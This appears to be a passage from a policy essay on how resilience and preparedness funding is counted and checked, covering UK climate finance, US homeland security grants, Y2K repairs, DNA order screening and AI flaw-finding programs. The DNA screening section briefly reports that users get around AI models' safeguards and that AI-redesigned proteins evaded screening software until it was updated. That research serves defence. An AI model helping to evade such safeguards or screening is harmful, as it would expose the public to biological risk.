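The recoding studies test relevance. Britain provides the clearest evidence on additionality, because its government changed the counting rules partway through a pledge to provide £11.6 billion of climate finance between 2021 and 2026. It made four changes in 2023, while its overall aid budget was shrinking. The amounts below come from *UK aid's international climate finance commitments*, a 2024 review by Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI).

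| Change | Added to the total |
| --- | --- |
| Count the climate-related share of general payments to development banks | £746 million |
| Count 30% of humanitarian aid in the most climate-vulnerable tenth of countries | £497 million |
| Recalculate the climate share of British International Investment, a state-owned investor | £266 million |
| Search existing programs for more that qualify ("scrubbing") | £215 million |

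Together these come to about £1.7 billion, or 15% of the pledge. ICAI concluded that the government had reclassified existing aid without allocating any more money to developing countries. Even after its review, it could not tell which programs officials had scrubbed or on what basis.

Some of the new figures may well be more accurate, but that does not make the money additional. The government used to count a fixed share of its payments to British International Investment, and now it looks at what the company actually invests in. As Gabbatiss (2025) points out in *UK climate aid to hit £11.6bn goal*, the pledge was supposed to double an earlier one of £5.8 billion, measured under the old rules. He attributes £528 million of the climate finance reported for 2024–25, or 18%, to the changes. To meet the pledge, spending had to rise by 2% in the final year under the new rules, compared with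 78% under the old ones. The government replied that it follows OECD guidelines and that the changes brought it into line with other countries, which is true of its counting method.

Looser counting also makes cuts look smaller. In March 2026 the UK government pledged about £6 billion in climate finance over the next three years, which press reports described as a reduction of up to 14%. Gabbatiss (2026), in *UK is ‘halving’ its climate finance for developing countries*, calculates a reduction of roughly 50% after adjusting for inflation and the accounting changes.

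The formula above also uses the reported total without adjustment, which can overstate the support provided. Two-thirds of public climate finance consists of loans that countries have to repay, according to Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report*. AI funders similarly inflate their totals when they count credits for their own models at list price.

### What AI funders count

The conditions for relabeling are all present in AI resilience, but there are far fewer records to check. A recoding study of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants, for example, would need a public list of them. One can still compare the kinds of work that funders, companies and experts have called resilience.

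| Work | Who counts it as resilience | Why it might belong | What would suggest relabeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI literacy and community grants | The 2026 international assessment, though not the Foundation that pays for them | People who understand AI are harder to fool | Recipients run the same courses as before |
| AI model safety | OpenAI Foundation | Outside testers may catch failures before they spread | Grants replace research that AI companies would have funded |
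| Effects on young people | OpenAI Foundation | Schools and parents can respond to harm if they know about it | An existing study of child development gets a new title |
| Jobs and the economy | OpenAI Foundation, though it runs this work separately | Workers who retrain recover sooner from losing a job | A training scheme counts everyone it already enrolled |
| Security and biodefense products | OpenAI | Defenders find flaws and outbreaks sooner | Customers drop a tool they were already paying for |

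Of these, retraining workers fits the usual meaning of resilience quite well, and model safety fits worst. A poor fit shows only that the definition is wide, which is reasonable if the funder writes the definition down before adding up the total, applies it to everything, and doesn't change it when the total is disappointing. The British changes did not meet the last of these conditions.

Proving that work was relabeled requires comparing it before and after the change. For a grant, evaluators need the recipient's budget, staff and planned work from the year before the money arrived. For a product, they need to know whether the company already sold the same thing under another name, and to whom. For a whole funder, they need to check whether spending in another category fell as resilience spending rose. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience program was a few months old when Zaremba described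 it, so it had no earlier resilience budget to rename. Any relabeling would more likely happen among its grantees, or at OpenAI itself, which has existing products to promote.

Zaremba makes something close to an additionality argument for the cybersecurity part of the program. He writes that large companies can pay to protect themselves, so the Foundation expects to concentrate on important organizations with fewer resources. This reasoning is right, and outsiders could check it by asking recipients what they previously spent on security. The argument is harder to make for model safety, because he also says that AI companies already invest heavily in it. He answers that the field needs independent institutions to evaluate models. That is plausible, because companies have little reason to fund critics they don't control, but it would not justify a grant for research the companies were going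 to do anyway.

Some evidence also points against relabeling. The OpenAI Foundation's community fund supports OCHIN, which helps health clinics use digital tools at more than 2,200 sites, and a program that trains local journalists to use AI responsibly. Both would pass as societal resilience under a loose definition, and a funder trying to inflate its resilience total would have included them, but the Foundation did not. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Foundation has not set a separate resilience target that would give it a reason to inflate the total.

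The label "AI safety" has had the same problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose as models became more capable in general. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The additionality problem with spending also applies to these scores, since they would have gone up anyway.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn that "societal resilience" could become an empty buzzword. They note that technology companies use the term to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation, and that it can shift responsibility onto the people who have to adjust. Even their own definition is broad. It includes changing who has access to resources, and they count tools that "democratize access to institutions" as a possible contribution,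 which almost any company that sells a chatbot could claim to make. They narrow the definition in practice by insisting that resilience is always resilience to something, and by choosing to focus on harm from AI agents.

### Work with more than one purpose

Defenders of broad labels can fairly reply that good projects often serve several purposes, as the hospital network's offline backups do, and that the network shouldn't have to pick one. Two lists can both include the backups without causing a problem, as long as nobody adds the lists together.

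When counting money, the development banks' rule is to include only the incremental cost, the extra amount spent because of the climate. If they can't separate it out, they are supposed to err on the low side. This is a good principle, but the World Bank had already agreed to it when it reported the houses in Nepal. It also leaves some disagreements unresolved. The Bank counted $313 million of a program in Ethiopia that gives food and cash to people at risk of hunger, partly in exchange for public works. Hattle accepts about $206 million, arguing that food and cash do not in themselves build resilience. One could answer that a family that doesn't have to sell its livestock during a drought will recover faster from it. More careful bookkeeping won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what resilience is.

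Negotiators from wealthy countries told Reuters that stricter rules could reduce the flow of money and the flexibility to respond to a fast-changing crisis. AI funders could make a stronger case for flexibility, since nobody knows which threats will matter in three years. But counting rules don't prevent spending, because a foundation can fund whatever it thinks is useful and still report separately how much of that money goes to resilience and how much is new.

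Narrow labels get stretched too. The original Rio marker had a specific purpose, reducing or absorbing greenhouse gases, but almost three-quarters of the projects that carried it could not be shown to do either. The United States had applied it to virtually all of its wildlife protection projects. So naming a single threat doesn't prevent relabeling, but it makes relabeling much easier to prove. Recording elephants clearly does not cut emissions. To show that training local journalists is not general resilience, a critic would first have to get the funder to say which harm the training is supposed to reduce.

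## How preparedness grants absorbed money without measured results

Naming a threat makes relabeling easier to prove, but relabeling is not the only problem. People who run a program also tend to do more of whatever their funders can count.

### What funders can count

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In an invented example, a county emergency manager has ten working days a month for preparedness. She can spend them buying equipment, which the state can count, or running drills, which the state can't judge from a distance. Radios are little use to crews who have never practiced with them, so the county's protection in this example equals buying days times drill days. Left alone, she splits her time evenly and the county gets 5 × 5 = 25 units of protection. Then the state starts rewarding counties for purchases,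 and she moves three days from drills to buying. The state sees purchases rise by 60%, but doesn't see that protection has fallen by 36%, to 8 × 2 = 16.

In the simplest version of the model, which leaves out the employee's dislike of risky pay, the best reward for a day of buying is

reward = value of one more buying day − (drill days it displaces × value of a drill day)

At the even split, one more buying day is worth 5 units but displaces a drill day worth the same. The best reward for buying equipment is therefore zero, even though the equipment is useful and easy to count. Holmström and Milgrom reach a similar result for a contractor remodeling a house, who should get a fixed fee if nobody can measure an essential part of the work. This assumes that people will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. If they won't, the funder has to find a way to measure the drills or assign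 them to somebody else.

Rewarding a measure can also make it less reliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. Purchases may once have been a fair sign that a county was well prepared, because the counties that took drills seriously also bought radios. Once purchases bring rewards, careless counties buy radios too, and purchases no longer distinguish them from the well-prepared ones.

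Some agencies are more exposed to this than others. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted them by what their managers can observe:

| | Managers can see the results | Managers can't see the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Managers can see the work** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Managers can't see the work** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a school |

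An army in peacetime can inspect its soldiers' boots and training schedules but can't find out whether it would win a war. Wilson argued that agencies in this position end up managing by procedure, because procedure is the only thing they can check. An agency that prepares for terrorist attacks is nearly always in this position.

Voters don't correct the problem. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) matched county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on their votes. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The $15 estimate is uncertain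 because the money wasn't assigned at random. It also comes from natural disasters, which are common enough to count, and is weak evidence of the return on preparing for terrorism. Still, the study is some evidence that preparedness can work very well without winning votes.

Congress spent tens of billions of dollars preparing for terrorism, although by this logic it should have spent little. The obvious reason is the shock of September 11, 2001. The form of the spending probably also helped it last, because voters can't see a prevented attack, but a mayor can announce a grant and show them the new truck it bought.

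### Nineteen billion dollars and a list

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) makes these grants to states, cities and other local bodies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of DHS, has managed them since 2007. The two largest programs are the State Homeland Security Program, which covers every state and territory, and the Urban Area Security Initiative, which covers the cities DHS considers most at risk.

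By March 2008, DHS had distributed over $19 billion in preparedness grants. In *Homeland Security*, Jenkins (2008) testified for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that FEMA's monitoring didn't show whether the money had improved the country's capabilities or reduced its risk. The monitoring also didn't show whether federal money was adding to state and local spending or replacing it.

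DHS's Target Capabilities List covered 37 things that governments should be able to do before, during and after a disaster, and included goals and metrics for them. But the list was generic and did not set quantities for any particular city or state to reach. FEMA was still developing measures for these capabilities in late 2010, and its officials described them as planning guidance, not requirements, according to GAO's *Measuring Disaster Preparedness* (2011). A similar list for the hospital network would include "restoring patient records" without specifying a number of hospitals or hours.

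DHS also calculated risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences. It used the results to divide the money, so it only needed to know each area's risk relative to the others. If every city had halved its risk, the relative scores would have stayed the same.

Congress could, however, see how much money was left. In January 2008, about $7 billion of the roughly $20 billion committed through 2007 was unspent, and Jenkins devoted part of his testimony to why the states were slow. The cause was often ordinary procedure. A city council had to accept the grant, or a state legislature had to approve the spending and was not in session, which could add four months. Pressure to spend idle money faster is reasonable, but it favors things a county can order from a catalog.

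### Congress asks for a measure

In March 2011 GAO told FEMA to use measurable requirements to assess what each level of government needed to be able to do and how far short it fell. GAO also suggested that Congress consider limiting the grants until FEMA had finished. According to *National Preparedness* (Maurer 2013), Congress then appropriated $875 million less for the grants than the president had requested for 2011 and $1.28 billion less for 2012, and a House committee complained that FEMA could not show how the grants had improved preparedness.

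Congress had also asked the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit network of public managers and scholars, for three to seven quantitative measures of the two largest programs. The academy's report, *Improving the National Preparedness System* (2011), is the best account of why measuring them was so hard.

The most persistent obstacle to measuring results was that the grants paid for the same activities as state, local and private money. The panel thought that separating out the grant money to measure its effect would break up the cooperation that made the system work. FEMA also had no complete baseline, because after the 2001 attacks distributing money quickly took priority over measuring what the country could already do. Years later, FEMA staff were trying to reconstruct the baseline from old grant reports. FEMA also relied on others to do the work and report on it. States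 had to pass at least 80% of the money on to local recipients, who were two steps removed from FEMA.

One obstacle, the lack of measurable national objectives, was easier to avoid. In August 2011 FEMA published a draft National Preparedness Goal that included such objectives for disaster response and recovery, but the final version, a month later, left them out. The panel said that states and cities would have to keep setting their own levels of preparedness, which might not meet the national interest.

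The panel proposed eleven measures, which vary widely in quality. One counts the risk assessments that FEMA has approved, but FEMA already required these as a condition of the grants, so the panel expected high scores. A much better one scores each capability on how it performs in real incidents and exercises, using a scale that defines every grade. Another counts the critical failures that keep recurring over three years. These last two come close to measuring what Jackson called response reliability. The panel warned against choosing measures because they are easy, but the easy ones on its list were also the ones FEMA could adopt with little trouble.

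### Sno-cone machines within the rules

Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, spent a year investigating the grants to cities, which had received $7.1 billion since 2003. *Safety at Any Price* (Coburn 2012) lists purchases that are hard to connect with terrorism. Officials in Michigan bought 13 sno-cone machines. Keene, New Hampshire, a city of 23,000, set aside money for an armored vehicle and told DHS it needed the vehicle to patrol events like the annual pumpkin festival. Columbus, Ohio, bought a $98,000 underwater robot. Cook County, Illinois, spent $45 million on a video surveillance network that failed.

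Lists like this are poor evidence of how the typical grant dollar was spent, because investigators pick the strangest items. Some of those items may also be useful. Columbus, for example, wanted the robot for underwater rescues. Even the Cook County network cost only about 0.6% of what the cities program had received.

More importantly, Coburn writes that FEMA let cities buy almost anything with a broad connection to preventing terrorism, so the purchases may have been within the rules. If they were, an audit could find that every recipient had complied without showing whether the grants achieved anything. He also cites the DHS inspector general, who found in 2012 that FEMA awarded states more money without a system for determining how much earlier grants had improved their capabilities. This finding is stronger evidence than the sno-cone machines because it describes how FEMA ran the grants,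 not just a few odd purchases.

Coburn also blames Congress for caring more about how much money its cities received than about how they spent it. The program grew to 64 cities by 2010, then budget cuts reduced it to 31 the next year. He reports that cities large and small were lobbying to get the money back. The law also guaranteed every state a minimum share of the state program's money. These are strong reasons for grants to continue whether or not they work.

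### States grade themselves

By the end of fiscal 2012 the grants totaled about $39 billion, and FEMA had replaced its list of target capabilities with a new list of "core capabilities" in 2011. From 2012 FEMA also required states and cities that received the grants to write a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, in which they pick the disasters that worry them most and decide how much capability they would need to handle them. States then report how close they are to that level.

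FEMA officials told GAO in 2010 that these state reports were open to interpretation and hard to compare. FEMA's first National Preparedness Report, in March 2012, acknowledged that in many cases there was still no quantitative or qualitative measure of performance. *National Preparedness* (Currie, 2018), a GAO testimony, put the total for preparedness grants at more than $49 billion. GAO had asked for performance objectives in 2011, and FEMA expected to finish them by 2020.

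The current system is better than the old lists in one respect, because its targets contain numbers. FEMA supplies standard sentences with blanks for each state to fill in. In a hypothetical example GAO gave in December 2025, a state aims to start cleaning up 1,000 hazardous material sites within a week. It estimates that it could manage 600, so it scores 60%. An outsider could in principle test that estimate, at least on a smaller scale.

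However, the state chooses both numbers. If it lowers the target to 600 sites, its score rises to 100% without anyone training a new crew. A state that wants more money can instead raise the target and point to the gap. Since states can have reasons to push their scores up or down, it is hard to guess which way the scores are biased.

GAO compared the 2024 ratings of ten states that had recently suffered major disasters. The states reported meeting between 12% and 90% of their response targets, with five below 20% and three above 75%. A state at 90% may be very well prepared, or it may have set easy targets. We can't tell which from the ratings, although they may show which tasks are harder. The median state gave itself 40% for moving people into temporary housing, 45% for search and rescue, and 100% for updating its emergency plans, which cost less than housing and are easier to declare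 finished.

### Named threats with spending quotas

In 2020 DHS directed part of its grant money toward named threats by introducing National Priority Areas. Recipients had to spend at least 5% of their grants on each of four areas: cybersecurity, crowded places, intelligence sharing and "emergent threats". DHS added domestic violent extremism in 2021 and raised the total minimum to 30%. In 2022 it replaced emergent threats with election security and community preparedness. The 30% rule still applied to state grants in fiscal 2024, according to NACo's *DHS announces $1.8 billion in preparedness grants to advance county security*.

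Naming threats in these quotas was not enough to make the spending accountable. By the time of GAO's *Homeland Security Grants* (2024), the grants totaled over $55 billion. GAO found that the projects it examined generally matched the priorities and that recipients as a group exceeded the minimums. But the minimums only set the share of money to be spent on each priority, and nobody had to show that crowded places had become safer.

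Election security shows how such a target can go wrong. In 2022 it was a priority without a minimum, and recipients spent at most about 0.1% of their grants on it. DHS then set a 3% minimum for 2023. Half of the 16 recipients GAO interviewed had trouble meeting it because they lacked expertise, had access to other federal election money, or saw no local need. One jurisdiction bought a single security barrier, which it may use only for elections. Another recipient had already invested heavily in cybersecurity and had to spend more on it than it otherwise would have. FEMA acknowledged in 2021 that the priorities might not match the areas of greatest need.

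It is also unclear why DHS chose these threats. The secretary of homeland security made the final decisions, sometimes verbally, and FEMA could not give GAO any record of the reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether the priorities were based on the risks.

Individual projects could also have vague goals, even when they named a threat. Houston received $720,821 under the heading of domestic violent extremism to train and equip its bomb squad. The expected impact was to enhance the team, "thereby reducing the risk of a terrorist attack within the greater Houston region." The squad could have set a measurable goal, such as reaching any part of the city and examining a suspicious package within a stated time.

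FEMA's supervision of the grants closely fits Wilson's description of a procedural agency. It put 280 of the 7,413 projects from 2020 to 2022 on hold, including 85 that fell short of the minimum spending requirement. Over the same period it carried out 42 desk reviews but only five site visits, partly because the pandemic stopped travel. It issued 14 corrective action orders in 2020 and 2021, and 12 of them were about policies, processes and procedures.

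### The grants in 2025 and 2026

Congress provided about $1.7 billion for twelve preparedness programs in fiscal 2025. The main uncertainty that year was whether the money would arrive. President Trump ordered a government-wide review of federal grants, and some states and members of Congress complained of delays. According to FireGrantsHelp's *FEMA opens nearly $1B in disaster preparedness grants after internal review*, FEMA opened applications a week after CNN revealed a proposal to cut several of the programs.

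*State and Local Homeland Security* (Reese 2026), a January review of the grants for the Congressional Research Service, still lists the "absence of clear metrics and transparent reporting" among the obstacles to evaluating them. DHS had archived its page on national priorities in August 2025 without publishing a replacement. Congress has debated for over two decades whether DHS should give general help against all hazards or target specific threats, and Reese treats the question as open. One pending bill would take FEMA out of DHS, and another would tighten oversight of the grants.

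FEMA is also losing the people who might measure the grants' results. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* reports that FEMA has lost experienced employees to staff cuts and has not assessed how its staffing decisions affect its ability to do its job.

Of these programs, a separate cybersecurity grant program is the closest to AI resilience. By August 2024, DHS had given 33 states and territories about $172 million for 839 projects, or roughly $205,000 per project. In its April 2025 review, GAO reported that the projects aligned with a standard list of cybersecurity functions. This shows that the money went to cybersecurity, but not whether a city would now recover faster from an attack. Recipients liked the program but worried about paying for the work after it ended.

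### The case for the grants

Many people who have worked with the grants believe the grants made a difference. The National Academy of Public Administration's panel thought that preparedness had improved since 2001 and that the grants had contributed significantly. It cited new cooperation between neighboring governments and the growth of homeland security into a profession. Most of this evidence concerns activities and outputs, but the panel knew the system well and based its view on more than 75 interviews.

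In *Emergency Management Performance Grants* (2011), IAEM and NEMA, the associations of state and local emergency managers, call one of the smaller grant programs the backbone of the country's emergency management system. Their members receive the money, so they have an interest in praising the program, but states do depend on FEMA grants. Six states told GAO in 2025 that the grants paid for between 42% and 74% of their emergency management staff. FEMA officials also say that joint training lets people from different agencies get to know one another before a disaster.

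Those staffing figures don't show whether the grants added to state spending or replaced it. If the states would otherwise have no one in these jobs, most of the money is additional, but if they stopped paying for the jobs once Washington offered to, much of it is not. Officials in one city told Coburn's staff that everyone had understood the grants as "seed money", which suggests that states and cities were supposed to take over the cost.

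Defenders of the grants most often cite the response to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The bombing killed three people and injured more than 260, and every injured person who reached a hospital alive survived. FEMA officials told Congress that grants had paid for training and large exercises in the city before the attack, and for the infrared camera that police used to find the surviving bomber in a covered boat.

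The training is good evidence that the grants could have helped, because it involved the same agencies doing much the same work. But Boston also has several major trauma hospitals, and medical teams were already at the finish line to treat runners. A resident had looked into his boat, seen the man and called the police before the helicopter arrived with its camera. The camera confirmed that he was there and let officers watch him from a safety distance, which helped, but less than finding him would have. The grants can't be credited with saving lives, because no similar city without the training was bombed that day to compare with Boston.

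### Not measured is not the same as not reduced

In these audits, GAO looked for a way to tell whether the grants had reduced risk and didn't find one. It did not conclude that the grants had failed. Even if they had halved the expected harm from terrorism, FEMA would still have had no complete baseline or common standard, and GAO would have written much the same reports. The audits are therefore very weak evidence about the grants' effect on risk. Critics who cite them as proof of waste claim too much, and so do defenders who point to the small number of large attacks since 2001.

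The audits are much stronger evidence about how well anyone could manage the money. If FEMA can't tell which projects work, it can't move money from the bad ones to the good ones. Even if the average grant did some good, the $55 billion probably bought less safety than it could have.

The lack of published results may count slightly against the grants. FEMA supported 71 exercises in 2024 alone, so there was plenty of performance to score, and officials usually like to publish impressive results. But they could also have withheld results for security reasons. A list of the tasks that a city fails in drills would be useful to an attacker, and the panel agreed that some of the data might not be suitable for wide release.

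### What AI resilience funding has in common with the grants

AI resilience funders face several of the same conditions as preparedness grant programs. They see the danger as urgent and want to make grants before anyone has measured a baseline. Much of their money goes to organizations that also have other funders, so its effect will be hard to isolate. The worst events are rare, and grant recipients will write most of the reports.

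OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its tools for people who protect essential services. The program will produce figures for accounts opened and flaws found, but learning how many of those flaws were fixed will take more work. If the company judges the program by usage, Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that recipients will put more effort into using the tools and less into the slower work of fixing flaws.

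Some of the pressures that kept the homeland security grants going are weaker for the OpenAI Foundation. No law guarantees each state a share of its money, and it can drop a project without losing a vote in Congress. It could also hold back part of a grant until the recipient shows results, which is politically awkward when the recipient is a state government. Ordinary cyberattacks are also far more common than terrorist attacks, so they will regularly test some of what these programs buy.

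But a private foundation has no equivalent of GAO. The public knows about the missing baseline and the single election barrier because Congress could send auditors to investigate. Most of what outsiders know about the Foundation's resilience grants is what the Foundation and its recipients choose to publish. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab should be easier to scrutinize, at least for its £100 million of public money.

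The biggest advantage of AI resilience programs is that they are new. The hospital network can still measure its starting point before it spends any of its $6 million, whereas by 2011 FEMA could no longer find out what American cities had been capable of in 2001.

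## How threat-specific programs set and check milestones

A baseline is most useful once a program has decided what it wants to change. Programs aimed at one named threat usually start from a pathway to harm. They choose a step to block, define what would count as blocking it, test whether they have succeeded, and publish the result.

Suppose the hospital network worries about one kind of attack, in which a criminal uses AI to find a flaw in one hospital's software, breaks in, moves on to the other eleven and locks all their records. The network decides to block movement between hospitals. Its milestone is that by December 2027, professional testers who start inside one hospital will reach another in fewer than 5% of attempts. An outside firm makes the attempts, and the network publishes how many succeeded.

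This avoids the long wait for rare events, because the testers can attack whenever they like. If 60 separate attempts all fail, the network can be 95% confident that it has met the milestone, because with a true success rate of 5%, 60 failures in a row would happen only 0.95^60 = 4.6% of the time. This only works if the testers are about as good as the criminals.

The test also measures only part of what a funder wants to know. Roughly,

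reduction in total risk = share of risk on this pathway × share of attempts blocked × share of blocked attackers who give up

If this pathway accounts for 40% of the network's risk, the network blocks 90% of attempts, and half of the blocked attackers give up instead of trying something else, total risk falls by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 18%. The milestone covers only the 90%, so someone still has to estimate the other two numbers. For accidents, the last factor is 1 because there is no attacker to try something else.

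### Year 2000 repairs

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000, they could mistake the date for 1900. US federal agencies listed their "mission-critical" systems and set out to repair, replace or retire each one that would fail. The target was to have all of them ready by March 1999. Route Fifty's *OMB pushes year 2000 cost estimate up by $785 million* (1998) reports that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, had brought this deadline forward from November.

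From May 1997, the agencies had to report their progress every quarter. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, the reports covered four stages: assessing the systems, renovating them, validating the repairs and putting the systems into use. The main figure was the share of critical systems that could handle the year 2000.

| Date | Critical systems ready |
| --- | --- |
| May 1997 | 21% |
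| November 1997 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| May 1998 | about 40% |
| March 1999 | 92% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The Y2K effort started with more than 6,000 critical systems, according to OMB's *11th Quarterly Report*. Nextgov's *Agencies '99.9 percent compliant' for Y2K* (1999) reported that only one was unfinished by the end, a battlefield command system for which the military had a workaround.

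The quarterly counts were useful well before the deadline. In June 1998 a GAO official, Joel Willemssen, warned Congress that agencies would miss it at their current pace, as Nextgov reported. OMB also named six agencies that were moving too slowly. If the trend from November 1997 to May 1998 had continued, only about 62% of systems would have been finished by March 1999. The agencies missed the target but came much closer than that. The projection was too low partly because a count of finished systems leaves out work in progress. In early 1998 the Defense Department had renovated 53% of its 2,915 critical systems but put only 9% into use.

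The agencies reported on their own progress, but GAO monitored them closely. It had issued more than 90 reports and testimonies on the Year 2000 problem by May 1999, according to Washington Technology's *Year 2000* (1999), and many agencies followed its guidelines on testing and independent validation.

The weak point was that agencies wrote their own lists of critical systems. Route Fifty reports that senior managers in several agencies had dropped systems from their lists by early 1998. If an agency has 100 critical systems and 35 are ready, dropping 20 unfinished ones raises its score from 35% to 44% without any repairs. Some of the dropped systems may never have been critical, but the percentage alone doesn't show which ones.

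The counts also covered systems rather than services. A benefit payment may go through several computers in different agencies, and it can fail even if each computer works on its own. When most repairs were finished, GAO (1999) described end-to-end testing and contingency planning as the main remaining challenges.

Very little went wrong in January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the Y2K threat had been real. Skeptics point out that Italy, Russia and other countries spent much less and also had few failures. Defenders answer that those countries depended less on old custom software and benefited from fixes that software companies had already sent to customers everywhere. The failures that did occur included one in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer that had not been properly repaired miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong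 estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The comparison between countries is better evidence than a quiet year usually provides, because the date change affected every country at once. It suggests that some of the repair spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the most important repairs were unnecessary, because the American and Italian systems were so different.

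Engineers could have settled much of this argument at the time by setting the clocks on unrepaired systems forward and watching what happened. Almost no other program can test so directly what would happen without its work. A public record of how many critical systems failed that test, and what each failure would have caused, would have shown much more about the threat than the percentage of systems ready.

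### Screening DNA orders

When a DNA order matches an entry in a company's database of dangerous sequences, staff review the order and check who the customer is. This screening matters more when AI models can supply good instructions for making a pathogen. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that AI models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, and that users can consistently get around the models' safeguards. They recommend screening orders worldwide.

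Coverage is the easiest thing to report. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders, has long estimated their share of the world's commercial capacity at about 80%. This industry figure measures an output, and it overstates the protection because an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order from them.

Test orders come much closer to measuring performance than the coverage figure does. In 2024, three MIT researchers, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, reported ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, harmless on their own, from 38 companies. Thirty-six of the companies, including consortium members, shipped them.

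But an inspector has to decide in advance how a company should respond to a test order. The MIT researchers were legitimate scientists, so a company that checks its customers might reasonably sell to them. A milestone such as "companies stop 95% of test orders" should specify who appears to be buying and whether the company has to refuse the order or just ask questions first.

Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants. Some of the four screening programs they tested missed many of these variants. The developers then updated their software, and in a second test the updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants most likely to still work.

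This is close to an ideal use of a milestone. The researchers found a specific weakness, several developers fixed it, and the same test showed how much the fix helped. However, the 97% depends on computer predictions of which variants would work, since the researchers did not make the proteins. Newer design tools may also produce variants that the updated programs miss. The researchers restricted access to the test sequences because a public list of those the programs miss would help people who intend harm, so outsiders need approval to check the result.

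### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 group of wealthy democracies backed a plan to have vaccines, treatments and tests for a new pandemic threat ready within 100 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, adopted the vaccine part as its main goal. Britain authorized the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

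A 100-day target needs a starting date. The G7 plan counts from the day the World Health Organization declares an international emergency, and by that count the Covid-19 vaccine took 307 days, more than 200 over the target. Moving the starting date by 19 days would make little difference to a miss that large, but it could determine whether a program that took 110 days met the target.

The plan's secretariat publishes yearly progress reports and a scorecard of the tests, treatments and vaccines in development for each priority disease. Having more candidates makes a fast response more likely, but the scorecard only measures outputs, and nobody can time the full 100-day response until a new pandemic threat appears.

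Smaller outbreaks provide some data on response times. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in September 2022, doses of an experimental vaccine took 79 days to arrive, and by then there were almost no cases left to study. During the next outbreak, in early 2025, researchers started vaccinating people in a trial four days after the declaration because the doses were already in the country. Outsiders can check this improvement from public dates. But it measures only how fast people can start using an existing vaccine candidate, and the hardest part of the 100-day goal is developing a new one.

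The connection between this milestone and harm is unusually well studied. In a modeling study, *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 8.3 million fewer people would have died if vaccines had arrived after 100 days. That is a strong reason to pursue the goal, but the estimate assumes that countries could also make and deliver the doses, which authorization alone doesn't achieve. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

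CEPI would also have trouble proving how much of any speedup it caused. Companies, universities and governments fund the same vaccine research, and better AI tools may speed it up regardless of their funding.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Two recent programs use AI to find flaws in software before attackers do. One is a contest whose organizers already knew the flaws, while the other works on real software whose flaws nobody knows in advance.

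The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with help from AI companies. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered AI systems that worked without human help to find and patch flaws the organizers had planted in open-source software (code that anyone can use and inspect). Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

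Because the organizers planted the flaws, they could count the ones the systems missed. They could also check each patch by attacking the repaired program and running its normal tests. The contest is therefore the most precise of these measurements, but it is also one of the furthest from actual harm. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and the winning systems won't make hospitals safer until someone uses them on software that hospitals run.

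Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, searches real software. The company gives partners access to its strongest models to look for flaws in their own products, and it also scans open-source projects itself. For the open-source work, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of results. On November 2 the counts were:

| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
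| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside firms' check, and some of those may not be real.

Anthropic also keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed it in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

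The figure of 217 probably undercounts the fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and found that Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Dividing 217 by all the candidates gives a fix rate of 0.6%, while dividing 629 by the flaws reported gives 12%.

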